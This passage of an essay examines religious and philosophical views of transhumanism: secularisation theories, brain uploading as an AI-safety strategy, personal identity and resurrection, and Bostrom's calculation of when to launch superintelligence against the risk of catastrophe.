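Historians and scholars of religion have made a related claim without defending any church. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western inventors had been trying since the Middle Ages to recover the perfection Adam lost, and that this religious project continued in work on AI, space travel and genetic engineering. Robert Geraci, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt alienated from a corrupt present and expected God to overthrow it, make a perfect world and raise the righteous in purified bodies. Geraci found a similar pattern in the futurists' books, with evolution or the advance of technology in the place of God.

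Even if Geraci is right about the pattern, it doesn't follow that the predictions are false. Whether a computer could run a working copy of a brain depends on how brains and computers work, not on where the idea came from. Christians are in an especially weak position to argue from the resemblance alone, because they believe that the original is true, and if hoping for life after death discredits Kurzweil, it should also discredit Paul.

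The likeness does give a reason for caution. People are apt to believe on thin evidence that death will soon end, or that they live at the turning point of history, so a forecast that includes both hopes needs more checking than one that includes neither. Fear can also mislead people. The books Geraci studied were mainly hopeful, but his comparison could be extended to AI safety, where a warning of human extinction may attract believers because it resembles religious accounts of the end of the world. That would explain some of the warning's appeal without showing that the warning is false.

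### Did transhumanists borrow it?

Noble and Geraci leave open a harder historical question that two German philosophers had already debated. Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern idea of progress is a secular form of Jewish and Christian eschatology. Greeks and Romans had mostly seen history as a cycle of growth and decline, while Jews and Christians saw it as a line from creation to a last judgement and lived in expectation of the end. Löwith argued that modern philosophers such as Condorcet, Hegel and Marx gave up God's part in the story but kept the line and the expectation.

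Antonio Magariello's *Secolarizzazione e transumanesimo* (2024) extends this argument to transhumanism. Magariello starts with Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit, each higher than the one before. Joachim thereby brought salvation into history, whereas earlier theologians had kept the two apart. Later, the French word *progrès*, which writers had at first used only in the plural for advances in particular arts and sciences, came to mean a movement of history as a whole. Magariello then turns to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought people had a duty to direct their own evolution and foresaw an "Ultrahuman" stage lasting hundreds of thousands of years or more. Magariello regards Teilhard and Huxley as fathers of transhumanism.

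Hans Blumenberg rejected this kind of history in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966). "Secularisation" had been the legal term for the seizure of church property, and he thought anyone who applied it to ideas should have to meet the same burden of proof as someone claiming stolen property. They would have to identify what was taken, show that it originally belonged to the Church, and show that someone else took it unilaterally.

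Blumenberg argued that the case for deriving the idea of progress from Christian eschatology fails by that standard. In eschatology God breaks into history from outside, whereas progress comes from what people do within it. By the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians also looked to the last judgement with more dread than hope, and it is hard to see how dread could have turned into confidence in human work. Blumenberg instead traced the idea to developments in astronomy and literature. Astronomers had learned that their measurements improved as records accumulated over long periods, so knowledge could grow beyond any one lifetime. Writers had stopped treating the literature of antiquity as a permanent standard. People then generalised from these successes to history as a whole.

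Blumenberg did not apply his tests to transhumanism himself, and they give mixed results when applied to it. The wish to escape death is older than Christianity, so the Church can't claim to have owned it. It appears in the Babylonian epic of Gilgamesh, with which Bostrom opens his history of the movement. The expectation of a single climax of history, after which the dead return in better bodies, has a much stronger Jewish and Christian pedigree, and Kurzweil even keeps the word "resurrection". But Joachim was an abbot and Teilhard a priest, so if they passed these hopes on to the modern world, nobody had to take them from the Church by force.

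Blumenberg explained the remaining resemblance as "reoccupation". Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an answer to what history as a whole means. Thinkers who abandoned the Christian answer still felt they had to provide one, so they turned the modest idea that things can improve into a guarantee that history has a destination. This explanation fits the Singularity rather well. Evidence can support or undermine forecasts about computing or ageing research, but the belief that they reveal history's destination answers a much older question and could be groundless even if every forecast came true.

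Juan Torbidoni (2020) defends Löwith in *Secularization, a valid category?*, arguing that Blumenberg attacked a straw man because Löwith never accused the modern age of theft. On Torbidoni's reading, Löwith meant that modern thinkers had moved a hope from beyond the world into it. Blumenberg's observation that God ends history in one account and people improve it in the other is then no objection, because moving the hope into this world is what "secularise" means. This answers the property test well, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence of influence, since two hopes can have the same structure without one having caused the other.

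On Torbidoni's reading, Löwith mainly objected that the modern view of history is incoherent. The ancients combined cyclical time with eternal recurrence, and Christians combined linear time with an end. Modern believers in progress want linear time without an end, yet still expect history to perfect human nature. Löwith accepted that science and technology advance, but he thought human nature stays the same and mocked talk of "man until now" and "man of the future". This objection would count against transhumanism even if transhumanism owed nothing to Christianity. But it assumes that nobody can change human nature, which transhumanists deny.

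Blumenberg pointed out that if history had a final goal within it, those who claimed to know the goal could feel entitled to use everyone else as a means to it. An advantage of endless progress is that nobody has that excuse. He was writing about philosophies of history, but his warning would apply today to a singularitarian who felt sure of the goal and believed that 10⁵⁴ years of future experience depended on reaching it.

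### What transhumanists reply

In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom denied that transhumanism is a religion, though he granted that it might serve a few of the same functions, such as giving people a sense of purpose. He thought it differed from religion because transhumanists try to realise their hopes in this world and rely on evidence and reason to do it. In *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*, the Catholic critic Michael Baggot takes this denial as a sign of how much Bostrom expects from technology. In Baggot's view, a technological copy of a dead person would fall short of true immortality, and he turns instead to Thomas Aquinas's account of how grace divinises people.

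Bostrom's reply is somewhat persuasive, because empirical hopes can visibly fail. Yudkowsky's target date for the Singularity, 2010, passed without one, but religious groups have also set dates and survived after they passed. A better reply is that Bostrom promises nothing. Christians base their hope on God's faithfulness, while he has spent much of his career listing ways the future could go permanently wrong. A person can long for a posthuman future and still think it quite likely that everyone will die first.

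The supposed final state is also less definite than critics assume. Magariello quotes More's principle that life and intelligence must never stagnate and should transcend their limits without end. Someone who believes this expects further improvement, not heaven. Magariello thinks this makes matters worse, since progress without a purpose becomes a fate that could end in humanity's self-destruction. More could answer that people can choose their purposes as they go.

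Religious transhumanists reject the choice between God and technology. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon, wrote *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (2024) in reply to Baggot, who had traced transhumanist hopes to both Christian orthodoxy and Christian heresy. Cannon is not embarrassed by a Christian origin. In *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* (2026), he argues that resurrection and immortality need not violate physics and may be practical aims. He objects to a "Christian humanism" that treats present biological limits as permanent. If he is right, transhumanism and Christianity are co-operating where critics see competition, though the critics would deny that anyone can build what he calls resurrection.

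### Technology can't cure sin

Peters's position is between Cannon's and the Vatican's. He thinks Christians should use technological creativity well, but that the hope of replacing religion with science leads to hubris, and hubris to mistaken ideas about people. The most serious mistake, he writes on Patheos, is to underestimate "the enduring power of original sin". Original sin is the Christian teaching that every human being inherits a damaged will. A person with a better memory and another 400 years to live would still have that will, and more power to act on it. In another Patheos essay, Peters reports a worry of the scientist and theologian Arvin Gouw that intelligence is valued too highly in both AI robotics and transhumanist eschatology.

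This argument doesn't depend on any likeness between transhumanism and religion, and it leaves people free to accept the technology. Its strength depends on what "sin" means. If sin is estrangement from God, technology can't cure it, but only someone who already believes in God has reason to worry. If sin is the human tendency to turn every new power to selfish or violent ends, an atheist can find evidence of it in history, but technology might be able to reduce it. Some transhumanists want to use drugs or genetic changes to make people kinder, and Peters would have to ask who would choose the changes, since the choosers would be sinners too.

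In its secular form, Peters's argument closely resembles a claim that many people in AI safety accept, though Peters doesn't apply it to that field. Yudkowsky gave up his early plan when he concluded that great intelligence does not give a machine good aims, and Peters makes a similar point about people. Anyone who accepts both points has reason to doubt that making the builders of AI more intelligent would, by itself, make them more trustworthy.

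## Would an uploaded mind be the same person, and a safe one?

To avoid having to give a machine good aims, some people in AI safety have proposed copying a human mind, whose aims are at least human, and letting the copy do the dangerous thinking. The plan works only if the copy behaves like the original person. Most theological objections to uploading bear on a different question, whether the volunteer would wake up as the copy or simply die. Nobody can yet make such a copy of a person, or even a faithful copy of a worm.

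### Scan, reconstruct, simulate

In their 2008 roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, and Nick Bostrom divided the engineering of mind uploading into scanning a brain, reconstructing its network from the scan, and simulating the network on a computer.

Scanning a brain in the necessary detail destroys it, because technicians have to slice it before they can image it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that the slices are often only tens of nanometres thick and that people still have to correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons from one slice to the next. This process produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

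A connectome leaves out much of what a working copy of a brain needs, because electron microscopes show the shape of a cell but little of its chemistry. Recordings from the living brain can supply some of the missing information, but no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once.

Zanichelli and colleagues follow the roadmap in distinguishing a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary left out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. A safety researcher has the same reason to want an emulation, because a good imitation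 of a trustworthy person may stop being trustworthy in a situation nobody tested.

The largest brain map by number of neurons, published in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count about 125 million connections among its more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), technicians cut the fly's nervous system into 66 pieces, and seven electron microscopes ran for a year. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) estimates that the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though AI did much of the tracing.

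*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the LessWrong forum, estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel so that its connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes, might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion. Reconstruction would be an additional expense. Its cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, but at that rate, reconstructing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Better software could reduce the cost of reconstruction much faster than it could speed up slicing and imaging.

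Brain emulation is further behind than brain mapping. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years. The most advanced model of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement. But its connection strengths never change, so it can't learn, and it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

In March 2026, the founder of the start-up Eon Systems reported "91% behavior accuracy" from a wiring map and a very simple model of the neuron in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The company's technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), was far more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons. A handful of its output signals steer walking controllers that engineers had trained separately to imitate real flies, and what the virtual fly sees has almost no effect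 on what it does. The model largely omits learning and hormones. Eon Systems warned readers not to take the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, responded by asking for agreed standards of success. The September map prompted more demonstrations, including one in which a virtual fly played the video game *Beat Saber*. The fly's creator admitted that it had overlearned a single track and made little use of its vision. Mineault (2026) wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

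Larger simulations exist, but they aren't copies of any individual's brain. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a detailed model of the whole mouse cortex run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and other groups have approached the size of a human brain by using much simpler neurons. Nobody has yet mapped a complete mouse connectome, let alone a human one, so researchers have to fill in most of the wiring in these models from general statistics.

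### The case for uploads as a safety strategy

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* identifies two hopes for emulation. One is that people could build emulations instead of ordinary AI, and so get very capable minds with better values. The other is that emulations could multiply the work of trusted people during the dangerous period when AI is overtaking its makers.

Both hopes address the problem that made Yudkowsky change his plans. If a mind's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, somebody has to supply good ones, and nobody knows how to write them down. A faithful upload would have the goals, scruples and common sense of the person scanned, without anyone having to define them. On fast enough computers, a team of copies might do years of alignment research in a few months. MIRI, for one, would prefer that enhanced or uploaded researchers do that work.

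*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of this. It describes an upload as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense" but still argues against the research. Bostrom had already given one reason for worry in *Superintelligence*, which is that researchers may learn enough about how the brain works to build "neuromorphic" AI long before anyone can copy a whole brain. Such AI would use some of the brain's methods without having any particular person's values, so a programme meant to make a safe mind could produce a dangerous one first.

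The 2026 memo gives this worry little weight. It estimates that an extra $100 million for brain emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes so little to AI progress. That seems right for a modest programme, since the leading AI models owe their abilities to training on huge amounts of data and almost nothing to connectomes. The estimate is less reassuring about a crash programme. Only spending on the scale of AI itself, hundreds of billions of dollars, would have much chance of producing uploads first, and nobody knows what else such a programme would discover.

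The more serious difficulty is that uploads may arrive too late to help control the first AI systems that need controlling. The memo concludes that human uploads are very unlikely to come before artificial general intelligence. Even with a superintelligence's help, it predicts they would take about another year, because technicians would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and slice a brain.

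The earliest uploads would not think fast either. The memo calculates that a human emulation running at normal speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 leading AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. It puts the world's stock of such chips at about 40 million by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, one per cent of that stock would run 20 emulations.

If hardware improves, an uploaded person could run at a thousand times normal speed and live through almost three years in a day. Nobody outside could hold a conversation at that pace. The uploaded person could also edit their own mind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls this an extreme state of being both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Decent people have governed badly with far less power and more human contact. Peters warned that technology leaves original sin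 untouched. He was not writing about uploads as a safety measure, but his warning applies to them because a perfect copy of the human will includes whatever is wrong with it.

An imperfect copy might be worse. Neurons adjust their connections over hours and days according to rules that nobody fully knows, because the microscopes that can resolve a connection destroy it, so researchers can't use them to watch it change. Most existing emulations leave these changes out. The memo compares an upload with slightly wrong learning rules to a person who has taken a psychiatric drug for years and is still recognisable, but with altered learning, emotions and personality. Such an upload could pass every test in its first hour but become a different sort of person by the end of the year, perhaps after its makers had come to rely on it.

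A defender could answer that uploads are easier to supervise than people, because colleagues could run an upload for short periods, compare it with earlier versions and go back to a saved copy if it started to drift. These precautions are sensible for software, but the proposal depends on the upload being as much like a person as possible. If it is a person, going back to the saved copy wipes out months of someone's life and perhaps kills someone.

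### Is a person a pattern?

A safety planner doesn't need to know whether the upload is the same person as the volunteer, because a new mind with the same skills and values would be just as useful. The volunteer has much more reason to care, since the scan destroys his or her brain.

Many transhumanists think the volunteer would survive. They argue that the body replaces most of its atoms over the years yet the person remains, so being that person can't depend on keeping the same atoms. The way the atoms are organised lasts, and it carries the person's memories and character. If a computer reproduced that organisation closely enough, on this view, the person would continue in the computer.

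It is easier to accept that an uploaded mind is the same person if the replacement is gradual. Surgeons might replace a patient's neurons one at a time with tiny devices that do exactly the same job, until none of the original cells is left. If the patient talked throughout and noticed nothing, it would be strange to pick one replacement as the moment he died. The philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the case in a 2010 essay on the singularity, thought gradual uploading was the kind most likely to preserve a person.

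But the usual proposal is to scan and copy, and the argument has a gap there. In an ordinary life, each state of the body grows out of the one before, so a single living thing carries on while its atoms change. This shows that people can survive the replacement of their matter, but not that they can survive the loss of that continuous life when only a description connects the original to the copy.

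Suppose technicians load a single scan of the volunteer into two computers. Both copies remember her childhood and say they are her, but they can't both be right. If each were identical with her, they would be identical with each other, yet they are in different rooms, and one may soon be cheerful while the other is terrified. Since they start out exactly alike, nothing could make only one of them the volunteer, so apparently neither is. But then it is hard to see how she could have survived if the technicians had made only one copy, because that copy would have been no different in itself.

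Bernard Williams raised this problem in the 1950s by imagining two men who both have all of Guy Fawkes's memories. One reply is that a copy is the original as long as it has no rival. But it is strange for a person's survival to depend on what happens elsewhere. On this view, a volunteer who woke up safely in one computer could cease to exist as that individual because a technician in another city switched on a second copy.

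Derek Parfit gave a bolder answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that neither successor would be the original but denied that this matters. He argued that people should care instead about whether somebody in the future is connected to them by memory, intention and character, and that having two such successors is no worse than having one. The view is consistent, and Parfit found it comforting, but it means that a company offering uploading could promise a dying customer only that somebody very like her would go on living.

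Some Christians reach the same conclusion more directly. In *Immortality Through Mind Uploading and Resurrection*, a master's thesis from Liberty University, Leis (2021) argues that uploading fails because it can't preserve the first-person self, which he takes to be distinct from the brain. His evidence includes the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's remark that electrical stimulation never made a patient believe or decide anything. Later work has weakened that evidence. Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported in 2009 that stimulating part of patients' parietal cortex gave them a strong intention to move, and that a stronger current made them believe they had moved when they hadn't. The duplication problem is a better objection because it makes no assumption about souls, so materialists have to answer it too.

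### The body that dies and the body that rises

Several theologians, including Roland Chia in Singapore, have compared uploading with the resurrection of the body. The classic text on that resurrection is 1 Corinthians 15, where Paul imagines someone asking what kind of body the dead will have. He answers by comparing the body to a seed. A farmer sows a bare grain, and something that looks quite different comes up. In the same way, Paul writes, a natural body is sown and a spiritual body is raised.

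A defender of uploading might welcome this passage, since Paul adds that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God. He evidently didn't expect the dead to get their old tissue back unchanged. Yet he still speaks of a body, and most scholars take "spiritual" to mean that God's Spirit gives it life, not that it is made of spirit. In Paul's comparison, the plant also grows out of the grain, while a server has no such connection with the brain that the technicians cut up. But a buried body rots, and Paul attributes the survival of the connection to God without explaining how it happens.

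In his thirteenth-century commentary on 1 Corinthians 15, Thomas Aquinas wrote that "my soul is not I," and that if only his soul were saved, neither he nor any other human being would be. He believed that the soul survives death but is only part of a person. By his reasoning, a machine that could extract a soul and preserve it would not save the person.

Aquinas's idea that the soul is the form of the body can sound like the transhumanist idea that a person is a pattern, since both the soul and the pattern organise matter and outlast particular atoms. But a pattern can be copied, as a file can be copied to any number of computers, whereas for Aquinas each soul is an individual thing that God creates as the form of one body. A scan would describe the living person, as a detailed portrait does, and making two scans would raise no question about which one was that person. If an upload turned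 out to be conscious, a follower of Aquinas could say that it was somebody else. This answer relies on an individual soul that no scan could detect.

The International Theological Commission comes closest to discussing uploading in paragraph 46 of *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which describes a way of thinking that reduces self-awareness to a series of pieces of information to be moved onto digital media "more resistant than human flesh". In the next paragraph, the Commission warns that people who remodel their bodies come to own a body instead of being one. In paragraph 117, it calls the body a gift. None of the three passages uses the word "uploading". The second is mostly about cosmetic surgery and the pursuit of a perfect figure, and the third is mainly about accepting one's body as male or female. A critic can fairly extend them to uploading, because someone who discards the body altogether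 has treated it as a possession. But the Commission asserts that a person is his or her body, and it offers few arguments that would persuade a transhumanist who disagrees.

Sloane (2023), an Old Testament scholar in Sydney, makes a more careful case in *Disposable Bodies, Disabled Minds, and Christian Hope*. He concedes at the start that an upload would be "otherwise-embodied" rather than disembodied, since it would depend on hardware and large amounts of energy and would probably have the simulated body that Bostrom describes. This concession weakens the charge of Gnosticism. Sloane still objects because Christians hope for a renewed physical creation in which they live with God and other embodied people, and he can't see how a permanent virtual existence could be part of it. Orthodox writers also insist on the body's place in salvation.

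Sloane then considers a compromise that a Christian transhumanist might offer. Many Christians believe that the soul waits somewhere between death and the resurrection, so perhaps an upload could wait in a computer. He rejects this even assuming that souls survive death, which he doubts. Traditional teaching holds that God judges, purifies and rewards the dead during that interval, whereas in a virtual world this would fall to the programmers, if anyone, and they would build in their own flawed values. The upload would therefore just be continuing in ordinary history.

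His strongest argument concerns people with severe intellectual disabilities. Transhumanists who define a person by memories, plans and reasoning have little to offer someone who has never been able to form a plan. Such a person knows other people largely through touch and bodily care. If she were uploaded as she is, she might be stranded in a world she couldn't understand.

Sloane writes about his brother Alisdair, who suffered a serious brain injury at the age of eight and died shortly before he turned eighteen. If technicians had uploaded Alisdair after the accident, he would have struggled even more in the virtual world than he did in the familiar one. If they had repaired his brain first, somebody would have had to decide which abilities to restore and what counted as normal. The repair raises a problem related to the better-known duplication problem, in which two copies are both candidates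 for being the original person. Here there is only one candidate, but it may be unclear whether he is still the same boy.

Sloane sees that this counts against Christians as well. When his brother Alisdair died, Sloane took comfort in the thought that Alisdair was now healed in body and mind. Disability theologians such as Nancy Eiesland ask whether a resurrection that removes a lifelong disability would erase part of the person, and curing someone disabled from birth would change far more than curing Alisdair. Sloane thinks the resurrection can meet this difficulty better than uploading can, though it remains a difficulty for both.

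### What does God's act add?

The resemblance goes further than disability. Bodies decay, and their atoms end up in soil, grass and other people. If God raises the dead by making new bodies from the old design, he seems to do what the copying machine does. Since he is almighty, he could presumably make two bodies from the same design.

The Christian philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in a 1978 essay that a person whom God rebuilt from scratch would not be the original person. He compared the case to monks who claim to own a manuscript in Augustine's own hand. They admit that the original burned centuries ago but say that God re-created it perfectly. Van Inwagen replied that God could make an exact duplicate, but it wouldn't be the manuscript Augustine wrote, because Augustine's hand never touched it. To keep the resurrection possible, he suggested that God might secretly preserve part of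 each corpse, though many believers find this harder to accept than the problem it is meant to solve.

John Polkinghorne, a physicist who became an Anglican priest, took the opposite view. In *The Faith of a Physicist* (1994), he described the soul as an immensely complex "information-bearing pattern" that is carried by the body's matter and develops throughout life. He believed that the pattern dissolves at death, but that God remembers it and will re-create it in a new environment of God's choosing. The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright has quoted a humorous version of this idea, in which God downloads our software onto his hardware until he gives us new hardware to run it on.

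Polkinghorne wasn't defending uploading, and he meant the pattern of a whole living body, whereas most uploading schemes copy the brain. But a Christian who agrees with him can't dismiss uploading on the ground that a person is more than a pattern, so the difference would have to lie in what God does with the pattern.

One possible difference between God's memory of a person and a scan is accuracy. God's memory would leave out nothing, while a scan may miss the chemistry that governs how the person learns. This advantage is real, but it is a matter of degree, and better microscopes would shrink it.

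God would also be more trustworthy than a company, since believers can be confident that he won't make two of anyone or keep a saved copy running for profit. But as an argument about identity, this relies on the old claim that a copy is the original as long as it has no rival. That claim applies equally to a laboratory with a strict rule against second copies, so God's good character doesn't help show that the copy is the original.

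Aquinas has a better answer, because he holds that part of the person, the soul, survives death and that God reunites it with a body, so nothing needs copying. A laboratory could not do this even with a perfect scan. But this answer is available only to people who believe in such a soul, and Polkinghorne gives it up by holding that the pattern dissolves at death.

He could still appeal to the traditional Christian doctrine that God keeps everything in existence from one moment to the next. On this view, the volunteer existed this morning only because God was sustaining her, and raising her would resume that act. A laboratory can rearrange what already exists, but it can't supply the act that made her the individual she was. This makes resurrection different in kind from uploading. But unless the act involves more than making an exact likeness, van Inwagen can ask why it doesn't produce a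 mere copy, as with the manuscript. And if God can sustain a person across a gap of centuries, he could also choose to sustain her through a move from brain to computer. Sloane himself allows that an upload might conceivably bear a soul or the image of God.

For that reason, the firmest contrast between resurrection and uploading is about salvation and has little to do with identity. Christians expect the risen to be healed of sin, judged justly and brought into God's presence, and a successful upload would gain none of this merely by continuing to run. The charge of misdirected hope rests on this contrast, so it doesn't apply to a researcher who agrees to a scan only so that a copy can work on AI alignment. The religious question for her would be whether she may let technicians end her life, or take her brain after a natural death, to create a mind that would have to live with the consequences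 of her choice.

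## Is a greatly extended life worth seeking, and worth an AI gamble?

Most people who want to put off death would probably rather keep their bodies than have a computer run a copy of their minds. If a superintelligent AI could stop those bodies ageing, people it might have saved would die during each year its builders spent making it safer. Bostrom has calculated how much risk this could justify for people now alive, which on some assumptions is a great deal. Religious arguments about long life matter here because the extra centuries of life are most of the reward for taking that risk.

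### The dragon and the surgeon

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) is about a giant dragon that eats thousands of people every day. After centuries of failed resistance, people stop counting the dead, organise efficient delivery of the victims and tell one another that being eaten is natural and even good for them. Eventually engineers build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king regrets that they didn't start sooner.

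The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for ageing. In the moral, reprinted with an animated version in 33rd Square's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2013), he allows that consolation made sense while nobody could do anything about ageing, but thinks it became harmful once scientists could identify promising research. He calls stories that counsel passive acceptance "deathist" and says they are now "fatal barriers to urgently needed action".

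The fable is effective against anyone who excuses an evil because it is familiar. It is less useful on risk, because the missile never threatens to destroy the whole kingdom, whereas a superintelligence might destroy humanity. Bostrom (2026) takes up that harder case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either.

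Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

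The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient risks her own life, but whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. The average also hides the most likely outcome, since life expectancy rises from 40 years to 140 even with a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies. Bostrom doesn't present the 97 per cent figure as a policy, and most of his paper is about the more realistic choice of how long to wait.

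### How long to wait

Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Suppose also that one person in 40 dies each year without superintelligence, and one in 1,400 after a successful launch. In this example, a year of life is worth the same whenever it comes, and people not yet born don't count.

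In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by five percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5 per cent of people die, but they would have had only an even chance of surviving a launch, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. The advantage shrinks as the risk falls, because a tenth of a small risk is very little. In Bostrom's model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has come down to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

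where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Here that is (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105), or about 19 per cent, which the safety researchers would reach in a little over nine years. By then about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died, and the rest face nearly a one-in-five chance of dying together.

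Another 20 years of the same work would cut the risk to about 2 per cent. By this calculation, the wait is not worthwhile, because almost two-fifths of the survivors would die during it. For anyone who also cares whether there are future generations, the lower risk would be well worth the wait.

Bostrom himself once argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than colonising space sooner. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each century of delay in colonising the nearby galaxies could mean the loss of 10³⁸ potential lives, most of them simulated on computers. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

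The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that someone concerned only with existing people would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the 2026 paper, works out that view. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse the view all things considered, though it might be one component of a better one. Readers may remember the paper's comparison to surgery but forget this qualification, as a critic in the same discussion predicted.

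The wait is longer if people care less about distant years or value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, and shorter if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the dangerous system is built, when researchers can test it. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

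On Bostrom's reckoning, the old, the sick and the poor should also generally want an earlier launch than young people in comfortable circumstances, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that developers who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques may not always make the world safer.

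In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that an AI catastrophe might kill him before he reached 65. His objection shows how much the conclusion depends on the starting figures, since nobody knows the present risk or how quickly research can reduce it. Yudkowsky would also like to live for a very long time, but he thinks a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If that risk is above 97 per cent, launching is wrong even by Bostrom's simplest calculation.

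### Why more years might disappoint

The calculation treats extra years as good. In *Spe Salvi*, his encyclical on hope, Benedict XVI (2007) questioned whether people really want to live forever. He admitted that everyone would like to put death off for as long as possible, and that those who love us don't want us to die. But he thought endless life would be monotonous and finally unbearable, "more like a curse than a gift".

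Benedict supported this with the funeral speech that Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, gave for his brother Satyrus. Ambrose said that death was not part of God's original plan, but that God prescribed it as a remedy after sin had filled life with toil and sorrow, to limit those evils. He argued that immortality without grace would be a burden. Benedict contrasted an endless series of days with eternal life, which he described as something like a single moment of complete satisfaction, outside time.

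The claim about monotony is a prediction about human psychology, and nobody has lived long enough to test it. A transhumanist can answer that a person who tired of life could stop taking the treatment. Even a Catholic might be allowed to stop, because the Church forbids suicide but allows patients to refuse treatment that has become too burdensome. This reply doesn't answer Benedict's contrast with eternal life, which doesn't depend on anyone being bored.

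Benedict XVI's (2010) second objection, in *Easter Vigil*, a homily at St Peter's, was social. If people lived for several hundred years, he said, humanity would become extraordinarily old, with no room for youth, and its capacity for innovation would die. Some of this depends on how many children people had and whether the treatment kept minds flexible as well as bodies healthy. But long-lived people could hold on to land, money and office for centuries, which no drug would prevent.

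Gilbert Meilaender, an American Lutheran ethicist, is more hesitant. In *Thinking About Aging*, published in First Things, he argues that ageing is a normal stage of life, not a disease. Yet he finds it hard to say why doctors should cure the diseases of old age one at a time but never slow the process that makes people vulnerable to all of them. He also doubts the popular compromise in which everyone stays vigorous until a sudden death. He asks what people would die of if their hearts, bones and immune systems remained sound, and why anyone would want them to die if they were still flourishing.

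Meilaender also points to a drawback that individuals may overlook. Some mice and rats live well beyond their normal span on 30 to 40 per cent fewer calories, but they reach puberty later and become less fertile. The same might not happen in people, but he thinks the link between longer life and lower fertility makes long life a question about children as well as about the person who wants it.

Meilaender's deepest objection, in his book *Should We Live Forever?*, is again that the hope is misdirected, because people long for something different in kind from more years. Moll (2013), in *Is Longer Better*, quotes him as saying that this longing "could not possibly come from more of this life", by which he presumably means that more of this life could not satisfy it. He insists that this life is good, but thinks it can't complete us.

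### Death as an enemy

Christians who favour longer lives can also cite strong precedents. Jesus healed the sick, and churches have run hospitals for most of their history without setting an age at which treatment should stop. According to John's Gospel, Jesus also raised Lazarus from the dead. Lazarus presumably died again later, so his extra years were not eternal life, but nobody in the story thinks he would have been better off without them.

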